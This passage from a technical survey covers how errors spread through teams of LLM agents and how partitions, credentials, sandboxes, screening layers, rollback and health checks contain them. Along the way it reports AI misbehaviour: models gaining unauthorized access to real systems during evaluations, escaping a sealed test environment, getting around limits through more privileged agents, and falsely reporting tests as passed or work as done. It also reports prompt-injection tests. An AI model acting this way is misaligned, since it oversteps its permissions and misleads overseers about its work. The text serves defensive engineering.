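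A stricter option is to give each agent its own memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which any one of three measures kept one user's entries from reaching another: partitioning the store, filtering it by owner, or checking the owner of each search result. Ordinary code can do all three. The survey also describes agents that passed goals to later agents through shared files after researchers turned off the memory feature. A partition therefore has to cover every place where one agent can write and another can read, including code repositories and logs.

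The planner needed to know that its note was out of date. Partitioning would not have helped, because the note was in the planner's own memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists the spread of stale entries among the main failures of shared memory, and proposes tracking where each entry came from and which version is current. If its notes were dated, the release team could have a script reject any version number recorded before the last production upgrade. This is easy if the version number has its own field, but if it is in a paragraph, a model has to find it first.

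### Tools and permissions

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Agents often have far more. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one common type of GitHub access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Agents also do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need. The paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30% of the time.

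*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. For a coder in the release team, these could work as follows:

- Tool inventory: the coder has no installation tool.
- Invocation: it can use the editing tool only while it has an open task.
- Arguments: it can edit only its own branch of the billing code.
- Data: its database queries return invoice dates but not customers' names.
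- Delegation: any helper agent that it starts gets no more access than the helper's subtask requires.

Popular frameworks leave most of this separation to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found no built-in confinement in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and only partial confinement in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran LangGraph but assessed the others by reading code or specifications.

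Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker, a program between the agents and the tools. When an agent delegates work, the broker issues a new credential that covers only the subtask, works only for the receiving agent and soon expires. It then checks every tool call against the credential, without using a model. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent that had inherited a full credential could take all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, it could take an average of 1.5. That average is the size of the delegated subtask, so the simulation mostly confirms that the broker works as designed. The more useful result is that the number of actions a faulty agent can take no longer grows as the company adds systems. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product of this kind.

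Dividing the tools between two agents can stop most planted instructions, even without a broker. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this on an email assistant, using 649 planted instructions that had already succeeded against a single agent. One agent read the emails and wrote a summary, and a second agent, which could send email, saw only the summary. Two of the 649 attacks (0.31%) still worked. Keeping a single agent but requiring it to write its summary in fixed JSON fields let 92 (14.18%) through, and combining both measures stopped them all.

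Some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second try against the original agent, so the improvement over the starting point is somewhat overstated. The comparison between the two measures is more informative because both faced the same attacks. With both in place, planted content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. It did no harm there because the second agent did not act on it as an instruction, but a false fact could do harm without looking like an instruction.

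Permissions for single agents also leave a gap when one agent can get another to act for it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) describes a version of this "confused deputy" problem in which an agent gets around its own limits through one with more access. The release team normally works this way. A coder can't install anything, but the release agent installs whatever the tester passes. The paper proposes tracking how information flows between agents and tools and applying fixed rules to the whole path. For example, a rule could let the release agent install only code that passed on a machine built from the production package list.

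*L3M* (2026) separates a builder, which cannot run what it has built, from a runner, which cannot change it. The runner identifies the program by a digest, a short code computed from the program's exact contents. This would ensure that the release agent installs exactly what the tester tested, but it would not ensure that the test was adequate.

### Execution environments

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running an agent's commands. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, which has its own copy of the files and limits on network access and resource use. If an agent deletes every file in its sandbox, it deletes only copies. The sandbox also keeps half-installed packages and runaway processes from affecting other agents.

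A sandbox doesn't stop false claims in the finished code or in the coder's message about it, because both still have to leave the sandbox. It can also hide an error if it differs from production. The release team's tester already ran on a machine separate from production, but that machine had the wrong library version. A test sandbox has to be isolated from production but match it closely, which requires a reliable source for its contents.

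### Budgets of time, tokens and money

In software, a "bulkhead" (a term borrowed from ships) is a separate pool of resources that keeps one part of a system from using up what the others need. Suppose the release team shares a budget of 10 million tokens a day. A coder that keeps retrying a failed edit could use all of it, and the tester would have to stop too. If each of the five agents has its own quota of 2 million, the tester can continue, but a busy agent can't use the tokens an idle one leaves unused.

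Quotas are among the easiest limits to enforce, because a program only has to count usage and stop it at the limit. They also predate language models. *JAM* (2022), a platform for conventional software agents, gave agents four privilege levels and had them negotiate for processor time. The case for quotas on language-model agents still rests mainly on general engineering experience. The contract that Jing and colleagues propose has no separate term for resources.

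A quota doesn't prevent mistakes that use little of it, and writing code for version 2 uses about as much as writing it for version 3. Separate quotas can also hide a shared limit. If all five agents reach their model through one account, a coder sending too many requests can use up the account's rate limit for everyone. An agent that uses up its quota may leave work that looks finished. A tester that stops halfway might report no failed tests, so the program that enforces the quota should mark the run as incomplete.

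### What one faulty coder can still reach

Suppose one coder has built for version 2 and has also started behaving erratically, repeating commands and editing files outside its task. The table adds one separation at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

| Separation added | What it protects | What the coder can still reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own context, typed messages | The other agents' instructions | Shared memory and files, every tool, and agents that rely on the values it reports |
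| Own memory and files | The other agents' notes and drafts | Every tool, and the shared code repository |
| Own narrow credential | Production systems, customer data and other repositories | Its branch of the code, the machine it runs on, and production through the release agent |
| Own sandbox | The host machine and the other agents' processes | The shared budget, and production through the release agent |
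| Own quota | The other agents' tokens and time | Agents waiting for its work, and production through the release agent |

By the last row, the coder can no longer do much damage by behaving erratically. But the wrong date handling can still reach customers, because it travels as ordinary work through a route the team needs. The script that builds the test machine from the production package list stops this error, because the tester no longer relies on the plan for its facts. For errors of this kind, a designer should therefore look at where each agent gets its information as well as what it is allowed to do.

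### Which limits code can enforce

These results partly support the case for structural limits over prompts. Ordinary code can refuse a network connection, compare a credential with a rule, check that a field holds a whole number and count tokens. It does so the same way however persuasive the agent's text is. In Cheng and Tsao's test, removing the email tool from the agent that read the emails worked far better than changing how that agent wrote its summary.

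However, some designs that look structural still depend on how a model interprets text. In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing system, the privileged agent was supposed to edit only near the lines it had received, but this limit was only a sentence in its prompt. Code could easily have enforced it, at the risk of blocking repairs that need changes elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' memory filter relied on a model to decide which details were specific to one user, a judgment that can't be reduced to a simple rule.

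Someone also has to choose the limits. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that often no developer writes an access policy for each of an agent's tasks, and the user who types the request may know little about security. Some systems therefore derive the permissions from the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated one may lead to broader access than the user intended. Code that enforces the permissions correctly will not prevent that extra access.

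So the argument is strong for limiting what an agent can do, but much weaker for judging whether what it writes is true. Code can check a claim only when there is something to compare it with, such as the production package list.

### Testing that a boundary exists

A limit that code could enforce may not be in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

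According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), neither the company nor its testing partner knew about the open connection until a review of about 141,000 past runs found three incidents. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January. The boundary had therefore been missing for months while everyone involved assumed it was there.

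Each incident involved a single agent, so the incidents are not evidence about how errors spread through a team. Anthropic also blames the models, which tended to disregard signs that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. But it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The prompt may have made matters worse, because a model told it has no internet access has reason to mistake a real system for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. Neither phrasing enforces the limit, but the instruction remains correct if the barrier is missing.

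Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The search is meant to catch flaws that remain even when a sandbox is configured correctly. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, which a check of the settings would probably not have revealed.

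The release team could run a simple version of this test before each job. A script inside a coder's sandbox would try to connect to production, read the planner's notes and install a harmless package with the coder's credential. If any of these attempts succeeds, the job should not start. The script has to run inside the sandbox because a configuration file shows only which restrictions the engineers intended, not whether they work.

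## Stopping and undoing errors at the boundary

Suppose the release team has a working boundary, and a script there notices that the plan names version 2 of the date library while production runs version 3. The script then has several options:

- hold the plan until a person or program has checked the version number
- reject the plan and return it to the planner, with the evidence, for another try
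- remove the version number and let the rest through
- forward everything with a warning
- stop the job

If the coders have already started, the team also has to undo some of their work. This is fairly easy for text that only the agents have read, and much harder for actions that affect anyone else.

### Screening messages claim by claim

Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts messages between agents and makes most of these choices automatically. It leaves the topology unchanged and treats every new claim as untrusted. Each message goes through five steps:

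1. Splitting. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini breaks the message into single claims. "Use version 2 of the date library and send reminders after 30 days" becomes two.
2. Comparing. The layer keeps a "lineage graph", which records each claim's source and time and the claims that support or contradict it. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones. A small language model, DeBERTa-v3-small, compares each new claim with the confirmed ones.
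3. Labeling. A claim is green if the confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
4. Handling yellow claims. In Speed mode, the layer forwards them with an uncertainty tag. In Balanced mode, it verifies those from influential agents, such as a hub, and treats the rest as in Speed mode. In Strict mode, it verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer retrieves evidence from outside the conversation and asks GPT-4o-mini for a verdict, which can turn the claim green or red or leave it yellow.
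5. Releasing or returning. If any claim is red, the layer holds the whole message and returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it drops the claims that are still red and forwards those still yellow with a high-risk tag.

Unverified claims stay out of the confirmed record, so agents can't turn a claim into evidence by repeating it. The limit on rewrites keeps an agent from resubmitting the same message forever. Xie and colleagues call returning a message "rollback", but it doesn't reverse any action the agent has already taken.

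### Infection control and usable results

To test the layer, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim per run in MetaGPT (a chain), AutoGen (a mesh) and LangGraph (a star). The agents worked on data analysis, mathematics and science questions. In some runs the researchers presented the false claim on its own, and in others they presented it in a way that made it look credible.

The comparison included three other defenses. With Reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks each message and replaces any it flags as unsafe with a placeholder. CFG, a control-flow guard, checks whether each handover of work between agents is allowed and looks for another route if it isn't.

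| Defense | Final product free of the false claim | Final product also usable | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The averages include the bare claims, which rarely reached the final product even without a defense. Against the credible-looking claims alone, infection control was about 86% for Speed, 90% for Balanced and 93% for Strict, but only 6% for Reflection. An agent that has accepted a false claim seems unlikely to notice it by rereading its own message.

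Strict used nearly three times as many tokens as Speed and produced usable results five percentage points more often. The token figures cover only the runs that ended safely, which makes defenses that rarely succeed look more efficient than they are. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, one usable result takes about 24,000 tokens with Speed, 40,000 with Reflection, 62,000 with Strict, 83,000 with CFG and 181,000 with AGrail. By this estimate, Speed needs the fewest tokens of the six.

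With AGrail or CFG in place, runs often avoided infection but didn't finish the task. Against one kind of credible-looking claim, AGrail kept 89.2% of AutoGen runs free of infection, but none of them produced a usable result. A run counts as uninfected if the false claim is absent from the final product, even if that product is useless. When AGrail rejects a message, the next agent loses everything in it, including any good code. When CFG rejects a handover and finds no other route, the work may never reach the next agent. Xie and colleagues' layer can remove one claim and keep the rest.

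The comparison is a little unfair to both, since Xie and colleagues adapted them from defenses designed for other purposes. Neither completed many tasks against bare claims either, with rates from 8% to 53% depending on the framework.

### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer in Strict mode to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Infection control | Tokens |
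| --- | --- | --- |
| Without splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking or return | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defense | 2.2% | 7,365 |

A layer that checked every claim but blocked nothing used almost five times as many tokens as no defense and did hardly any better. This fits the failed runs described earlier, in which a problem was often flagged but nothing removed the error. Before adding more checks, a designer with a limited budget should therefore make sure that a failed check stops something.

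Any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time has a standard deviation of 49 points. The paper treats its 40.0% result as unstable because of that standard deviation, but a standard deviation of that size does not indicate instability here.

### How far the results carry over

The layer needs a knowledge base of true facts to compare claims with, and Xie and colleagues built theirs themselves, for 60 tasks whose answers they could look up. Speed mode doesn't verify new claims, so the layer can reject a claim only if it contradicts something already confirmed. Since warnings without blocking achieved so little, Speed's good results probably depend on what the record contained from the start. In the release team, the claim "version 2" would be red if the record included the production package list. Otherwise it would be yellow, and Speed would pass it on with a tag.

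The checking models are small and old. In a test on human-labeled claims, DeBERTa-v3-small marked 2.3% of unsupported claims as supported, and GPT-4o-mini marked 20.5%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 52 claims, in which 2.3% would be a single mistake. GPT-4o-mini also gives the final verdict during verification, but there it can use retrieved evidence. Newer models would probably do better, but a verifier prone to the same mistakes as the agents could still confirm them.

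Results were weaker on LangGraph. Infection control against one kind of credible-looking claim was 58.3% in Speed mode and about 85% in the other two modes. Against the other kind, it was 76.7% in all three modes, so more verification made no difference. Xie and colleagues don't explain why.

Balanced mode's token use also varies with the topology. It was about the same as Speed's on AutoGen and nearly as high as Strict's on LangGraph, probably because a mesh has no hub to single out, while in a star most messages go to or from the hub.

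The layer seems to slow the spread of errors but not stop it. In LangGraph, the fitted transmission probability β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 with Speed and 0.04 with Strict. Both values still satisfy the growth condition, so an error might spread further in a longer task.

### Circuit breakers and quarantine

Xie and colleagues use the term "circuit breaker" for the rule that takes over after too many failed rewrites. In conventional software, a circuit breaker is a small program between a caller and a service that might fail. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the pattern. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes three states:

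- Closed. Requests pass through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set period, it opens.
- Open. Every request fails immediately without reaching the service, and a timer runs.
- Half-open. When the timer expires, the breaker lets a few requests through. If they succeed, it closes and resets the count. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

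A circuit breaker keeps callers from waiting for a service that is down and prevents a flood of requests to a service that is recovering. In the release team, a breaker could stop sending work to a coder after, say, three rejected changes in an hour.

A breaker can only count detected failures. The planner never crashed or timed out, so an ordinary breaker would have stayed closed throughout the faulty release. A breaker for agents should also count work that an evaluator rejected.

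The timer is also less useful for agents. An overloaded server may recover if callers stop sending it requests, but a planner with an old note in its memory will still have the note an hour later. Someone should correct the cause before the breaker goes to half-open. The trial request could be a job with a known answer.

Callers also need something to do while the breaker is open. *Circuit Breaker* suggests queuing the request or, in some cases, showing stale data. Queuing would suit the release team better, since its trouble began with stale data.

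Stopping one agent can mean stopping others. When one of 17 agents failed in a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), six others that depended on it, directly or through other agents, were also blocked. The simulation marks agents next to the failure as "triggered" and those further away as "quarantined", which gives responders an order to work in. Blocking by dependency is cautious, because some of the six may never have used the faulty output. It also leaves seven of the 17 agents idle until someone has checked them.

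### Retrying an action

Rewriting a message takes only tokens and time, but repeating an action can duplicate its effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. It cuts the connection after the server makes the change but before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees an error and can't tell whether the change went through.

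A retry limit caps the number of duplicate effects but does not prevent the first one. With a simple rule of retrying up to three times, 58% of trials on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 produced a duplicate effect. Among trials where the same setup completed the task without the fault, only 21% recovered correctly. When the connection failed before the server had changed anything, 78% of such trials recovered under the same rule, and none produced duplicates.

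One remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the server recognize a repeat and ignore it. Attaching keys raised recovery only to 33%, because just three of the 12 services used them. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery reached 97% and the duplicates disappeared. On four tasks, checking whether the change had gone through before retrying raised recovery from 43% to 75%.

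Neither remedy did well when the fault interrupted a change halfway. Keys recovered none of those trials, and checking recovered 26%, all on one of the four tasks. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few tasks, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that can see the damage from a half-finished change may still have no way to repair it.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the outside world. Neither step recovers the tokens and time already spent.

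*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps information from the abandoned attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a return to an earlier state, from which it continues with a lesson about what went wrong. Without that lesson, the agent might well repeat the mistake. But an agent can only request a return if it suspects a problem, and the release team's agents saw only passing tests.

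Choosing the right checkpoint can also be difficult. If the release team returns to the moment before the planner wrote the plan, the old note is still in the planner's memory, and the planner may retrieve it and write the same plan again. The team has to correct the note and then find every decision that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls this kind of rollback the rarest capability, because it requires a record of which actions each stored fact influenced. Xie and colleagues' lineage graph provides part of such a record, for claims in messages.

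Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can also cause new harm if the agent no longer remembers what it did afterward. It may pay the same bill again, with a new request number that makes the payment look different. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging every irreversible tool call outside the agent. If a restored agent makes an equivalent call, the system returns the recorded response instead of running the call again. If the call differs in substance, such as by naming a different recipient, the system blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. A language model decides whether two calls are equivalent, so this protection can fail too.

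### Compensating actions

When a system cannot restore the old state, it may be able to compensate with a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund for a payment. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced this approach for databases in 1987 under the name "saga". Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied it to language-model agents. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If the fourth step of a job fails, the system runs

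C₃, C₂, C₁

in that order. In their example, agents book a flight, a hotel and a train. If a later booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones in reverse and pays any fees. It also records which steps depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on a few planning problems, such as getting a family to a dinner after a flight delay, and reported no success rates. The experiments involved schedules, so they show little about whether real cancellations would work.

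During recovery, a model can contradict what has already happened. When a traffic alert arrived at 1:00 PM, DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which a driver left for the airport at 1:05, although under the original schedule he had arrived there at 12:40. A log of completed actions that the model can't rewrite would guard against this mistake.

A system can also record its actions as it runs so that it can reverse them later. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions. STRATUS decides whether to keep or reverse a group of changes based on a measure of severity.

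### Effects that nobody can take back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A sent email does not meet the last condition. The release team's company can reinstall the old billing software within minutes, but customers have already read the reminders, and some may have paid early. An apology is a compensating action, but it cannot make customers unread the reminders or reverse any early payments.

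Restoring internal files can also do damage when several agents share them. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the old and new versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed someone to resolve them. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row added later. A team working in parallel should therefore check for later changes before restoring anything.

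Waghmare and Sufi also drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. These ratings are rough. When one of them reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only half of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were higher.

### Holding an action until the work is final

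A sent email can't be recalled, so it is safer to delay sending it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction, a set that should take effect together or not at all. The system runs reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It queues irreversible actions and tells the agent so, then releases them only when the transaction is complete and no earlier work on the same resources is pending.

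Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 messages that should not have gone out, because the work behind them had failed, timed out or become outdated.

| Method | Messages that went out anyway |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Holding until the transaction is final | 0 |
| Holding, but with the message tool in the wrong class | 300 |

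All the methods delivered the 500 valid messages in a parallel test. Two older techniques also stopped every invalid message, though they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on a person classifying each tool correctly.

Holding also can't make two outside actions succeed or fail together. If a transaction ends by sending two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent.

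Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether an action's content is right, but provide a place to attach such a check just before release. In the release team, every step succeeded and every test passed, so Atomix alone would have sent the reminders. A check before release could have stopped them by comparing each reminder with the due date on the customer's invoice.

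## Checking whether an agent is healthy

Checking each reminder before release would not reveal that a coder had crashed, that the tester had spent an hour waiting for a locked file, or that the release agent had edited customer records. A health check can separately test whether an agent is running, making progress, staying within its permissions, and producing correct output. An agent can pass three of these tests and fail the fourth.

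| Question | Signal | Test | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the agent running? | A heartbeat, meaning a short message it sends at regular intervals | Did a heartbeat arrive within the time limit? | The agent runs but does no useful work |
| Is it progressing? | A counter of finished steps | Has the counter gone up since the last check? | The agent finishes steps that lead nowhere, such as the same failed edit |
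| Is its work correct? | The finished code, answer or record | Does the result match a requirement or a known fact? | The evaluator makes the same mistake, or never ran |
| Is it within its permissions? | A log of its actions, written by the tools | Do the rules for this task allow each action? | An allowed action has the wrong content |

The faulty release failed only on correctness, so a permission check would not have caught it. The release agent was allowed to install code that the tester had passed.

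### Heartbeats and timeouts

When an agent's heartbeats stop, a monitor can't distinguish a crash from a slowdown, so it has to use a timeout. A shorter timeout detects crashes sooner but raises more false alarms about slow agents.

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, measured this trade-off for 13 failure detectors, which are algorithms that decide when to suspect that a machine has crashed. They tested ten of them on recorded heartbeats between machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium, with simulated crashes. At ten heartbeats a second, the best results work out as follows:

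| Crash detected within | False alarms per machine per hour |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 180 |
| 0.2 seconds | 115 |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 |
| 2 seconds | 0.8 |

No detector was best under all conditions. One recording also contains a gap of almost four minutes between heartbeats from a machine that had not crashed, long enough to trigger nearly any practical timeout.

Agents need much longer timeouts than servers because a single model call or test run can take minutes. False alarms can also do more harm. If a monitor wrongly marks the release agent as crashed and starts a replacement, both may install the change.

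*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft for discussion, describes a protocol that lets each agent declare its own heartbeat interval, from 1 to 300 seconds. A status server marks the agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence (25 seconds for a 10-second interval), which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay.

Heartbeats may continue after the work has stopped, for example if a separate part of the program sends them. The draft therefore recommends sending them from the agent's main work loop, together with a counter that goes up after every model call, tool call or message. If the counter doesn't change for too long during an active task, the server marks the agent as stalled. Time spent waiting for a person's approval doesn't count toward this limit.

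This counter measures activity, so a coder that keeps retrying a failed edit raises it with every attempt without making progress. For the release team, a better measure would be the number of different tests that have finished, which a script on the test machine could count without relying on the tester.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines the term based on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users observes a problem but its own monitor observes none.

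In one type of incident, a virtual machine lost its network connection, for instance because of a driver bug. Its heartbeats still reached the monitor because they went through the host computer instead of the broken connection. Nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained.

In another incident, a storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that assigned data to servers. The manager kept sending data, and the server crashed repeatedly because restarting it did not fix the cause. When the system finally removed the server, the remaining servers took on more load and began failing in the same way.

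Huang and colleagues observe that gray failures often worsen until the system goes down, at which point the monitor detects them too. An agent with an outdated note may never go down, so the monitor may never detect the problem. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that the usual probes can't distinguish a correct response from a wrong one if both arrive with a success code.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, apply the idea to language-model agents. They define a gray failure as a lasting decline in an agent's work while it continues to respond normally. One wrong answer proves little, since healthy agents also make mistakes, so their detector looks at a series of scores:

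1. Neighboring agents score each output from 0 to 1.
2. The detector subtracts this score from the recent average of healthy neighbors on the same kind of task. The result is the agent's shortfall.
3. It averages the agent's last eight shortfalls, giving x̄.
4. It compares x̄ with the average shortfalls of the healthy neighbors, whose median is m and whose 25th percentile is p:

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

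An agent whose z is at least 1.2 gets closer review, and one whose z reaches 2 twice in a row stops receiving ordinary work. For example, if x̄ is 0.35, m is 0.05 and p is −0.05, then z is 3.

To test the detector, Chen and colleagues switched two of six agents to a much weaker model. The detector isolated one after 8 tasks on average and the other after 12. In a separate test with one pair of models, a fixed score threshold also isolated all four healthy agents, while comparing agents with their neighbors isolated none. After the researchers restored the original model, the isolated agents took about 45 tasks to return to normal work, partly because an isolated agent is eligible for a trial task only once every ten tasks.

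These failures were fairly easy to spot, since healthy agents averaged a review score of 0.89 in an audit and degraded ones averaged 0.08. An outdated note about one library would be harder to detect because it would lower the scores on only a few tasks, if the reviewers noticed it at all. Comparing agents with their neighbors also can't reveal a decline that affects all of them.

### A tester that ran no tests

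Suppose the release team's tester misspells the name of the test folder. The test program finds no tests and exits without an error, so the tester reports "all tests passed". The table lists the available evidence, starting with the source closest to the tester.

| Source | What it shows | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tester's own report | "All tests passed" | It is the claim that needs checking |
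| The transcript | A test command, with an output of zero tests | A reader has to notice the zero |
| A peer's opinion | Another agent's approval | The peer may have read only the report |
| A separate monitor | 0 tests started, compared with 412 in the last release | The expected number can become outdated |
| The outside world | A trial invoice with an ambiguous date gets its reminder on the wrong day | The check takes longer, and on live customers it would come too late |

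Evidence from farther outside the agent is usually harder for the agent's mistake to affect, but there are exceptions. A peer that reads only the agent's report adds almost nothing, so the transcript is better evidence than that peer's approval. Within the transcript, commands and their outputs deserve more weight than the agent's comments, because the surrounding software records the commands and outputs.

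Some of this reading can be automated. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts a test run as passed if the test program's summary lists passes and no failures, or if a test script finishes cleanly. If neither gives a clear result, the run counts as "unknown". A summary of zero tests should also count as "unknown", and a release script should stop on that result. In at least 43 of the 300 misses that the paper examined, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the output's last mention of that test still reported a failure.

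Leading coding agents seem to rarely skip tests altogether. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps for which the author could read the tool calls. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, concealed a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, but most of the 14 configurations never did any of them. The count combines the three behaviors, so false claims about tests were probably rarer.

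A more common problem is that an agent reports more than its tests covered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking, and reported "Done". In four of six unsupported reports about newly built agents in *AgentSWE* (2026), the code reported as working had never run in its final form.

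Even the right tests can miss a fault. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 893 runs in which a coding agent's own test had passed. In about half of them, the agent had tested the module or file that contained the hidden grading tests, yet 28% of the patches from that half still failed the grading.

For the release team, the simplest remedy is to have a script run the tests and record how many ran, how many passed and which version of the code they covered. The release agent would then act on that record instead of the tester's message. Similarly, after a crash in *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, the coordinating agent reads a log in Git, a version-control system, to see which tasks are confirmed. It never treats an agent's own memory as authoritative.

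### Evaluators that disagree

A record of tests helps only where tests exist. For work such as customer service, companies often have a language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent did well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared this method with others on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini produced 2,160 conversations, and each one received a verdict from several evaluators:

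- Native scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- A model judge reads the conversation and the tool calls. A second version also receives the company's policy.
- A boundary check looks only at the moment of commitment, when the database changes. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether one happened.

A judge's consistency is poor evidence that it is right. When the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 92.3% of those that native scoring marked as failures.

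Two people, including Im, also labeled 120 of the conversations. They found 11 in which the agent made a change it should not have made, such as canceling a reservation against the airline's policy.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |
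| Boundary check | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |

The judges in this table saw the full conversations. The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it rejected most of the correct conversations too.

The boundary check's perfect record on forbidden changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark's answer key called for no change, which is the same condition the boundary check tests. Its agreement with the human labels is better evidence, because the two labelers did not see the answer key. On that measure, the difference between the boundary check and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy was not statistically significant.

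The boundary check mostly tests permissions and gives little information about correctness. In 53 conversations, people judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and the boundary check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task required a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The release team's installation was also an expected change with the wrong content, so a boundary check would have passed it.

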